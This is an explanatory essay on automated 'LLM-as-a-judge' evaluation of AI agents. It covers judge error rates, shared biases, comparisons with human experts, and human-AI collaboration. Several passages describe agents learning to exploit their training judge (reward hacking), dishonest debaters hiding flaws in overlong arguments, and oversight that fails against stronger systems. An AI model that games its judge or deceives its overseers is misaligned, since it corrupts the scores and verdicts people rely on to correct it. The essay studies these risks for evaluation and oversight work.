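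| Study | Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 27% | 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 82% | 7% | 0.74 |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 96% | 41% | 0.58 |
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini | 92% | 15% | 0.77 |
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 99% | 52% | 0.51 |

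Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen 3.5 have almost the same kappa but make opposite mistakes. Ma and colleagues chose Sonnet because it rarely passes bad work, and they treat the success rates it produces as lower bounds. For the same attempts, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate was 48.8% with Sonnet as the judge and 58.5% with Qwen.

A larger model isn't always a better judge. In iOSWorld, GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini did, and it failed 27 of the 52 trajectories that people had passed. It was also the strictest judge in MM-ToolSandBox, so it may be consistently strict. A developer who has measured a judge's strictness could partly correct for it, for instance by changing the instructions, but would then need to check the revised judge against people again.

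These rates are also imprecise. Sonnet passed 2 of the 56 trajectories that the experts had failed, but with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 12%.

### Consistent but wrong

Judges are often very consistent. When Ma and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same trajectories, the agents' success rates varied by less than two percentage points. Different judges also ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. This consistency helps developers compare two agents, but judges that make the same mistake can produce the same wrong ranking.

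In their August 2026 study of European Court of Human Rights cases, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had automated judges rate the same legal reasoning that law students had assessed. The automated judges agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the experts' consensus. Their agreement alone might have made them seem more reliable than the experts.

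The disagreement among the experts complicates this result, because even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with their consensus if it is noisy. For example, if half of the variation in the consensus scores were random error, a perfect judge would correlate with them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. The sample was also small. But noise in the human ratings wouldn't explain why the automated judges agreed so well with one another. They must have shared some standard that wasn't closely related to the experts' standard.

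iOSWorld shows a milder version of this pattern. Apart from GPT-5.4, which was unusually strict, the judges had kappas of 0.74 to 0.90 with one another and 0.67 to 0.79 with people. A second judge would therefore catch fewer mistakes than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

### Position, length and family

Some biases that AI judges share have been known for years. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had models compare two chatbot answers, then compare them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. The researchers also padded lists in some answers with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

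Those models are now obsolete, so the figures illustrate the problem but may not reflect its current size. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that better models are harder to fool with simple padding. A judge that scores one trajectory against a rubric can't favour the first of two answers, though the order of the criteria might still influence it. It can also mistake a detailed report for good work, so the instruction to ignore the agent's own claims matters.

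The agent studies provide more recent evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family. Ma and colleagues compared two judges with a third, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the same trajectories.

| Judge | Agents from its own family, compared with Gemini's scores | Other agents, compared with Gemini's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.9 points lower | 4.2 points lower |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 6.8 points higher | 1.3 points higher |

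Sonnet was about equally strict with all agents, while Qwen was noticeably more lenient with Qwen agents. Most of the Qwen agents were small models, so Qwen may be lenient either toward its own family or toward the kinds of mistakes small models make. Human verdicts on each family's trajectories would help show which explanation is right.

Jang and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.4 Mini favoured OpenAI's agents when judging. It passed about 3 percentage points fewer of their trajectories than Gemini 3 Flash did. It also passed about 4 points more of Claude Opus 4.6's trajectories than Gemini did, so the lower rate for OpenAI's agents wasn't just a result of stricter judging overall.

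In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself below four Claude models, which Wang and colleagues found reassuring. This is weaker evidence, since a judge biased toward itself could still rank itself fifth if it deserved a lower rank. Family bias seems to vary by judge, and in these studies it was smaller than the differences in how strictly judges graded overall.

### What makes a trajectory hard to judge

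The OSWorld-Pro judge had to answer four questions about each step, and its performance varied greatly between them.

| Question about the step | Judge's macro-F1 | Second person's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

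A completed task usually leaves visible evidence, such as a saved file. To assess whether a task is feasible, the judge has to consider what else the agent could have tried. A menu option that isn't visible may not exist, or it may be in a submenu that the agent never opened. Progress can be ambiguous too, for example when the agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions are more subjective, and people did agree on them slightly less. But a second person scored over 90 on both, so subjectivity can't account for most of the gap in the judge's scores. On feasibility, the judge didn't score far above the 46 it would have got by calling every step feasible.

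More reasoning made this problem worse. People called 15.3% of steps infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol called 9.7% infeasible with no explicit reasoning and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Perhaps a model that thinks for longer finds more ways the agent might have succeeded. Reasoning did improve GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on completion, from 67.8 to 94.3, so no single setting is best for every question.

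In iOSWorld, the judge disagreed with people on roughly 15% of criteria about whether the agent reported something correctly, and on none of the 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something. Jang and colleagues call the judge "perfectly reliable" on simple actions, but that is too strong, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 10% with no errors in 27 cases. It is plausible that the judge is more reliable on simple actions than on reports, but it also erred on 11.5% of criteria about opening an app, which is just as visible as a tap.

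Visual evidence is another source of difficulty. In EVIDENT, the judge and people nearly always agreed on whether a task looked complete. Most of their disagreements were about the evidence in tasks that depended on images, icons or layout. Some of these were about standards of evidence rather than perception. In one case, a person accepted an answer based on search results, while two of three judges required the agent to open the city's own alerts page.

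Trajectory length seems to have little effect on agreement, at least when the judge works from extracted evidence. The EVIDENT judge agreed with people 89% of the time on both the shortest trajectories and the longest, which had 35 to 50 steps. Many agents now work for much longer than that.

For the database clean-up, an automated judge could probably confirm reliably that the agent dropped four tables, if the log shows the commands and their results. It would be less reliable at deciding whether a failed backup had been impossible or the agent had given up too soon.

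### Why a judge needs testing again on new work

A judge's score on one benchmark can change with the agent, the question or the share of good work. In iOSWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini, as the judge, agreed with people on 89% of trajectories by Claude Opus 4.6, but on 81% of those by GPT-5.4 Mini itself and 75% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two agents had only 32 trajectories each, so chance may explain some of the drop. Still, a developer who tested the judge only on Opus would have been too confident in it.

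Changing the question the judge is asked can have a larger effect. In MM-ToolSandBox, a model also plays the user, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges whether this simulated user behaved sensibly. One person labelled 100 trajectories and found that the user had misbehaved in 10. The judge caught only 4 of these, though it caught 96% of the agents' failures on the same trajectories. It agreed with the person on 77% of the trajectories, less than the 90% it would have reached by always answering that the user had behaved well, and kappa was only 0.14.

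Even if a judge's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same, its agreement depends on how much of the work is good. The experts in MM-ToolSandBox passed 44% of the trajectories. The measured rates for the two judges imply these results for other mixtures:

| Share of good trajectories | Agreement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Agreement, Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 83% |
| 44%, as measured | 86% | 87% |
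| 90% | 75% | 92% |

Qwen and Sonnet look interchangeable as judges on the original benchmark. For a strong agent that usually succeeds, Qwen would agree with people much more often, because Sonnet would reject over a quarter of the good work. Sonnet would be the better judge for a weak agent.

The difference is especially important early in training, when most attempts fail. If only 10% of attempts are good, about 31% of the attempts Sonnet passes would be bad, compared with about 63% for Qwen. Training with Qwen as the judge would therefore mostly reward attempts that people would have failed, even though Qwen had the highest kappa of the four judges that Ma and colleagues compared.

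## Can automated judgement become better than an individual person's?

Ma and colleagues compared four automated judges against the experts' majority verdict, which they counted as correct. A judge that disagreed with the majority was therefore marked wrong, even if the experts had missed something. This kind of test measures how closely a judge agrees with the majority, but it cannot show whether the judge is more accurate than the majority.

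"Better than people" can also mean three things. An automated judge might be right more often than a typical individual, such as the engineer reviewing a clean-up late on a Friday. It might beat the best available expert, perhaps the administrator who designed the database, or a panel of experts who judge separately and then combine their verdicts. There is good evidence that automated judgement can beat a typical individual on some tasks. The evidence that it can beat the best expert is weaker, and scoring a judge against a panel's own labels can't show that it beats the panel.

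### Formulas and clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a paroled prisoner would reoffend. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a meta-analysis of 136 studies. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage didn't depend on how experienced the experts were.

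This evidence is stronger in one respect than most tests of AI judges, because the researchers could usually find out what had happened to the prisoner or the patient and didn't have to treat anyone's opinion as the truth. But a formula can use only the facts it is given. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go this week too, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg would predict otherwise. The engineer is in a similar position when she knows the accounts department still needs the inactive customers' records but the judge's prompt doesn't mention it.

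Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus model of man* (1970) used a method closer to how developers train a reward model. Twenty-nine clinicians had read the personality-test scores of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a simple formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, the formulas matched the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians' own judgements did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

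A formula can beat the person it copies because it is consistent. A clinician may weigh each score roughly the same way for every patient, but tiredness or distraction sometimes changes their judgement. The formula applies the clinician's usual weights every time.

Each formula that imitated a clinician was only slightly more accurate than that clinician, though. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46. Goldberg had also found that adding and subtracting five of the test scores gave the right diagnosis about 70% of the time, while the clinicians were right 62% of the time on average and the best of them 67%. On this task, beating the best clinician took a rule based on real diagnoses.

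### What averaging can and can't remove

Goldberg's formulas removed one person's lapses. A model trained on many people's judgements can also remove mistakes that differ from person to person.

Suppose five reviewers judge whether a clean-up was acceptable. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four are right 36.0% of the time, and exactly three 30.9%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With 11 reviewers, the majority is right 92% of the time. A model that learned to predict the majority's verdict would be more accurate than any of the people who taught it.

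The developer can use one reviewer's label per trajectory instead of 11 if the errors are random. Random errors form no pattern for the model to learn, so they mostly cancel out over thousands of examples.

Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. Suppose polished summaries fool every reviewer on 20% of trajectories. On the other 80%, reviewers make errors independently and each is right 87.5% of the time, so each is right 70% of the time overall.

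| Number of reviewers | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 80% |

In the second case, adding reviewers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. A model trained on more labels from the same kind of reviewer would only learn the shared mistake more reliably.

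A preference for length may be a real example. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether language models could stand in for people in research on human feedback, found that crowdworkers and simulated judges both preferred longer chatbot answers. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the longer answers were probably more useful, so not all of this preference is an error. But if people favour length for its own sake, adding more people to the panel won't correct it.

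### How agreement hides a better judge

Developers often check whether an automated judge agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. This comparison can show that the judge is roughly as good as a person, but it is a poor way to find a judge that is better.

Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An automated judge that is right 85% of the time, also with independent errors, agrees with one of these people 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 64% of the time. The judge makes half as many mistakes as a person, but its agreement rate is only six points higher. Even a perfect judge would agree with the person only 70% of the time.

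Agreement is more misleading when people share errors. With the reviewers who all fall for polished summaries, the figures are:

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A model that copies a very large panel | 80% | 90% |
| Another reviewer | 70% | 82.5% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 70% |

A perfect judge would disagree with people every time they are all wrong, so it would score lower on agreement than an ordinary reviewer. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would therefore reject it.

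If errors are independent, InstructGPT's contractors were each right about 84% of the time, and the reward model, which agreed with new contractors 70% of the time, was right about 79% of the time. By these estimates, the reward model was slightly less accurate than one contractor, although it had learned from the labels of many. Averaging many people's judgements can make a model more accurate than the people who labelled its data, but only if the model can learn the task.

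*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found four models that agreed with experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers to factual questions by comparing each with a correct answer. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The four models, which the researchers call "super-consistent", had average kappas with the experts of 0.804 to 0.813.

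Judges that make fewer random errors than people should show this pattern, but so should judges that follow the most common opinion, including its mistakes. Han and colleagues accept that the result could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases. The differences are also tiny, so even on the more favourable reading they are weak evidence that the judges are better than people.

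### Comparing the judge with one more person

A more direct method is to compare how well the judge and an additional person predict what a group of people will say. Dubois and colleagues did this for preferences between two chatbot answers, measuring agreement with the majority view of three crowdworkers. Another crowdworker agreed 66% of the time, a pool of 13 simulated judges 65%, and GPT-4 with the best single prompt 68%.

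If every pair had a right answer and errors were independent, the additional crowdworker would be right about 74% of the time and the best GPT-4 prompt about 77%. The lead is small, and the researchers chose that prompt after comparing several, which makes it look a little better than it would on new answers. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the result is mainly useful as an early sign that a model could match one person on this kind of task.

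GPT-4's labels were less useful for training than human labels, even though GPT-4 matched a person's agreement rate. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of a model trained on human labels to those of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. This comparison favours human labels because the people who judged the answers came from the same small pool as those who labelled the training data. Lee and colleagues later found no such gap for summaries or helpful dialogue.

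### A statistical artefact

An automated judge can seem to outperform individual experts merely because it is compared with the average of their scores. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations*, Selak, Krechel and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about simulated factories. Two experts and four models rated 30 of its answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the average of the two experts' ratings by 7.33 points on average, while the experts differed from each other by 10.67. Selak and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1's apparent advantage over the experts is a statistical artefact.

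The average of two experts' judgements is easier to agree with than either expert's alone, because it has less random error. A judge compared with that average therefore has an advantage over one expert compared with the other.

To estimate how much easier, suppose each expert's rating is the right score plus an independent random error with variance σ². The difference between the two experts' ratings then has a variance of 2σ². The average of their ratings has an error variance of σ²/2, so a judge as accurate as one expert differs from that average with a variance of σ² + σ²/2 = 1.5σ². If the errors are bell-shaped, the judge's average distance from the experts' average will be √(1.5/2), or 87%, of the average distance between the two experts. In this study, that is 9.24 points.

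GPT-4.1's 7.33 is still lower than 9.24, so on these assumptions the artefact explains less than half of the gap. The rest may be real, but with only 30 answers it could also be due to chance. GPT-4.1 was also the best of the four models on those answers. The other three were off by 11 to 15.67 points, which is worse than we would expect from an equally good expert.

### The alternative annotator test

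*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring the judge and the person against the same standard. Suppose three database administrators label 100 clean-ups as good or bad. The test leaves out one of them, A, and uses the other two's labels as the standard.

For each clean-up, the researcher counts how many of the other two administrators agree with the automated judge and how many agree with A. Whichever has the higher count gets a point, and both get one if they tie. For example, the judge might get a point on 85 clean-ups and A on 80. The judge beats A if its share, 0.85, is significantly higher than A's share, 0.80, minus a tolerance. The researcher repeats this for the other two administrators and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the administrators.

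The tolerance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a tolerance of 0.2 and enough data, a judge that gets a point on 70 clean-ups could still count as beating an administrator who gets a point on 80. A judge that passes is therefore a reasonable replacement for one more person given its lower cost, but it isn't necessarily better than a person.

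The results depend heavily on this choice. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as rating restaurant reviews and describing skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But in an analysis of four of the models, all four failed on every dataset except one when the tolerance was below 0.05. These models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were therefore often acceptable replacements, but the test rarely showed that they were better. A failure doesn't prove that a model was worse, because the test requires a statistically significant difference.

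Performance also varied within a task. On the skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features, such as asymmetry. A single overall result could hide a judge's weakness on the feature that matters most.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge always gives the annotators' majority verdict when the labels are categories and their average when the labels are numbers. If two administrators miss a wrongful deletion and the judge flags it, the correct answer counts against the judge. The test can therefore show that a judge represents a group better than its individual members do, but not that the judge is better than the group.

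An automated judge can also outperform careless annotators more easily than careful ones. The researchers recommend using experts where possible and reporting how much the annotators agree, so that readers can tell how demanding the comparison was.

### Beating three legal experts

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter version of the test, with no tolerance. Three legal experts, each with a Swiss master's degree in law and a completed or ongoing doctorate, scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. The automated judge combined GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 and used the lowest of their three scores.

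| Expert left out | Judge closer to the other two experts' average | Expert closer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 answers | 14 answers |
| Expert 2 | 34 answers | 16 answers |
| Expert 3 | 37 answers | 13 answers |

The judge beat all three experts, including the best of them, and none of the three results is likely to be due to chance. The experts weren't careless, as their scores had an average correlation of 0.70. But they differed by 1.95 points on average, which left room for a more consistent judge to do better.

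The judge may also have won some comparisons because the experts differed in strictness and its scores fell in the middle. Suppose three equally knowledgeable experts give the same answer 4, 6 and 8 because one is strict and another is generous. A judge that gives it 6 will be closer to the other two experts' average than either the strict or the generous expert is, even if it understands the law no better.

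Much of the judge's knowledge also came from people. It scored each answer against a professor's model answer, using a prompt that two legally trained researchers had refined in a pilot study. Fan and colleagues tried several models and combinations as judges against the experts' scores, so the reported result may slightly overstate how well the judge performs. They showed that a carefully designed judge, given a professor's answer, can match the group's grading more closely than an individual expert does. They didn't test whether it could recognise a good legal argument that the professor hadn't thought of.

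### A newer test with some true labels

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and checks whether the three labels still agree as well as before. A model passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

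The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model's label than with three human labels. In these cases, the model may be better than a typical annotator, rather than just cheap enough to replace one.

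Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, where adding a model's label raised agreement from 0.72 to as much as 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement). On a dataset about loneliness, agreement fell from 0.90 among humans alone to 0.61 when the best model's label was added.

A judge's agreement with people can rise because it is right more often or because it shares their mistakes. Omar and colleagues point out that no test based on human labels can show which. They could check on one dataset, photographs of ten kinds of object such as animals and vehicles, because the correct labels were available. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

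This is direct evidence that models can equal or beat a typical individual on a simple visual task, and that the test can detect when they do. It is less informative about judging agents, because the reviewers of a long trajectory may all overlook the same error, such as a missing backup, whereas people rarely all mislabel the same simple image.

### When an agent trains against the judge

An automated judge that is better than the average reviewer may no longer be better after an agent has trained for a month to get high scores from it. Dubois and colleagues observed this with models trained on human preferences. As a model's scores from the reward model rose, people at first liked its answers more, but beyond a certain point they liked them less.

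No such decline appeared when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, but GPT-4 also judged the results in that experiment. If the model had learned to exploit a weakness in GPT-4's judgement, its scores would have gone up. A developer who uses the same judge for training and testing can't tell from the scores whether the model has improved or has learned to exploit the judge.

Defenders of automated judges can reply that agents also learn to exploit human judges during training. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some evidence of this, although its training had bugs. The useful comparison is between an automated judge and a person after an agent has trained against each. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human labels make reward models easier to exploit. If so, a consistent automated judge would have an advantage, but it would lose that advantage if an agent found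 one of the judge's consistent mistakes and exploited it every time.

Developers can limit the damage from an agent exploiting its training judge by having a second judge, or a group of experts, score the agent's work and keeping those scores out of training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the independent scores fall, the agent has probably found an exploit.

### When judges share errors

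Using several automated judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose three judges are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all three make the same mistake on 10% of cases and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 89% of the time.

Models from the same family may share training data and methods, so their errors are probably less independent than those of models from different developers. Partly for this reason, Fan and colleagues combined models from three developers. They also used the lowest score, so a model that scored its own family too highly couldn't raise a grade. But using the lowest score makes grades that are too low more common, and it can't correct an error that all three models make. Models from different families may also have learned from much of the same text.

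Human panels have a similar weakness, because experts who studied the same textbooks can overlook the same fault. Their agreement is then as uninformative as agreement among three related models. To test whether an automated judge is better than a panel, researchers need a reference label that comes from neither.

### Judging work that people can't judge

For some work, even a panel of experts may be unable to say which answer is right. There may then be no human verdict worth using as a reference label, and without one researchers can't use the usual tests to measure how accurate an automated judge is. They have three main ways to get a label without an expert's verdict on each answer.

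**Waiting for an outcome.** Meehl's field used this method, and it can work for problems that no expert has solved. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models data from 118 scientific problems and asked them for a formula that explained it. They then tested each formula on data the model hadn't been given. On their scale, the best published formula scores 50 and a perfect prediction 100. GPT-6 averaged 51.3, so it did about as well overall as the best published formulas. No expert has to recognise a model's formula as an improvement, because the test shows whether it predicts the new data better than the published one.

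Formulas that predicted well were not always scientifically valid, however. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics included a peak that doesn't exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in how well they fitted the data, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. Huang and colleagues therefore also used an automated judge with a rubric, and checked its verdicts against the majority verdict of five experts. Predictions could be checked against outcomes without human judgement, but the standard for scientific validity still came from people.

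In a second version of the task, the researchers built a simulator around a new formula, so they knew the correct answer. The models had to discover the formula by running experiments in the simulator. GPT-6 scored 72.5 out of 100 for recovering it, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.5.

The study also found that the models often came up with better formulas than the ones they submitted. When they chose among several finished attempts, they captured only a small part of the possible gain. A model may therefore be unable to recognise an excellent answer it has produced, and developers shouldn't assume that a model's judgement improves as quickly as its ability to do the work.

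A researcher can **plant an error** in correct work and see who finds it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code, and OpenAI's model caught more bugs than people who were paid to review the code. Anthropic also planted commands, and its automated check caught them far more often than testers did.

Planting errors could work beyond human ability because creating an error is much easier than finding one. Someone who can't follow a 200-page proof can still change a plus to a minus in a computer-verified copy. If a judge finds the change more often than the best mathematicians do, it is better than they are at finding that kind of error.

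Testing a judge on errors that a person inserted may overstate its accuracy, because those errors may be easier to spot than one an agent makes after misunderstanding its goal. False alarms are also hard to count unless the original work has been checked thoroughly, because the judge may flag a real mistake that nobody had noticed.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models defend opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which has won. One model might claim that a clean-up was safe, while the other points to the log line showing that the agent dropped a table the billing software reads. The engineer then has to check one line instead of 400 steps. The method relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

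Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters can read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, which made some false claims easy to expose, but many disputes about an agent's work have no equivalent of these quotations.

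Newer estimates give more reason for caution when the gap in ability is large. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system were 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. A chess player at that disadvantage would expect to score about one point in eleven games. The estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other kinds of oversight.

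A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the flaw, even though the opponent knows there is one. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, under certain assumptions about the argument.

Debate can produce a wrong verdict. To measure how often it does, researchers still need questions with known answers, so they test debate on stories that the judge can't read or on problems that someone has already solved. Those tests can't show whether debate is as accurate on questions that nobody can answer.

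## How should judgement be divided between people and machines?

Debate combines a person's judgement with a machine's, but most combinations are simpler. The engineer might read a model's warning before she approves a command, or a program might send her only the commands it classifies with low confidence. In experiments, a person and a model together have usually done worse than the better of the two alone, even though pairing them seems likely to help if they make different mistakes.

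### Does combining them help?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

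The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse (*g* = −0.54). One study in the set used the same design for different tasks and shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
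| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

The loss from combining people and machines was clearest on decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as in an approval prompt. On tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive but not clearly different from zero.

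The comparison is demanding because nobody knows for certain beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. If the two are about equally good, picking whichever happened to score higher also makes the baseline slightly too high. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23.

Newer studies show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed on its own, so the second figure rests on much less evidence.

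People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, but even with no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

### Helping people judge

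Few of these experiments were about supervising AI. In one that was, McAleese and colleagues compared human contractors with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-era model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, other contractors preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

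Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Removing false alarms is useful in code review, where they waste programmers' time, but it wouldn't have saved the engineer's customer records.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) improved results by choosing which cases people judged. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from its Gemini model's answers and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

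On the 280 sentences where this confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with these difficult sentences. The results for three conditions show why the form of help matters:

| What people could see | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
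|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

When people saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or a confidence score, they relied on it too much and accepted its mistakes. Showing them quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments had no clear effect, perhaps because people didn't read that much text.

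Sending the difficult sentences to people who had the quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That figure may be a little high, because the team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences and let participants from earlier rounds return. Practice did improve accuracy, with individuals without help rising from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. In that round, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than no help.

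Two studies covered a wider range of tasks, with less encouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried routing on questions about subjects including science, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans for unsafe actions by agents.

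| Study | AI alone | People alone | Routing between them | People right where AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 8.9% of items |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 0.3 points below the better one, on average | 12.7% of items |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, a perfect router would have reached 78.0%, so there was plenty to gain. The difficulty was knowing when to believe the person. A randomly chosen correct answer from the AI had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average of −0.3 points is also generous, since it uses whichever routing rule did best on the test data.

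People's judgements were less independent when they had help from a model. Without help, people gave the right answer on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, that fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy barely changed. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that comparisons between these groups don't prove that the help caused the change, but a second method, which used Gemini to divide each item into smaller questions, produced a similar drop.

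This suggests that the engineer's approval screen should show her the row counts and the relevant log lines, and leave out the model's opinion until she has formed her own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the reviewer's view before revealing the agent's recommendation. Shi and colleagues list the same idea as something still to test.

### When should an agent ask?

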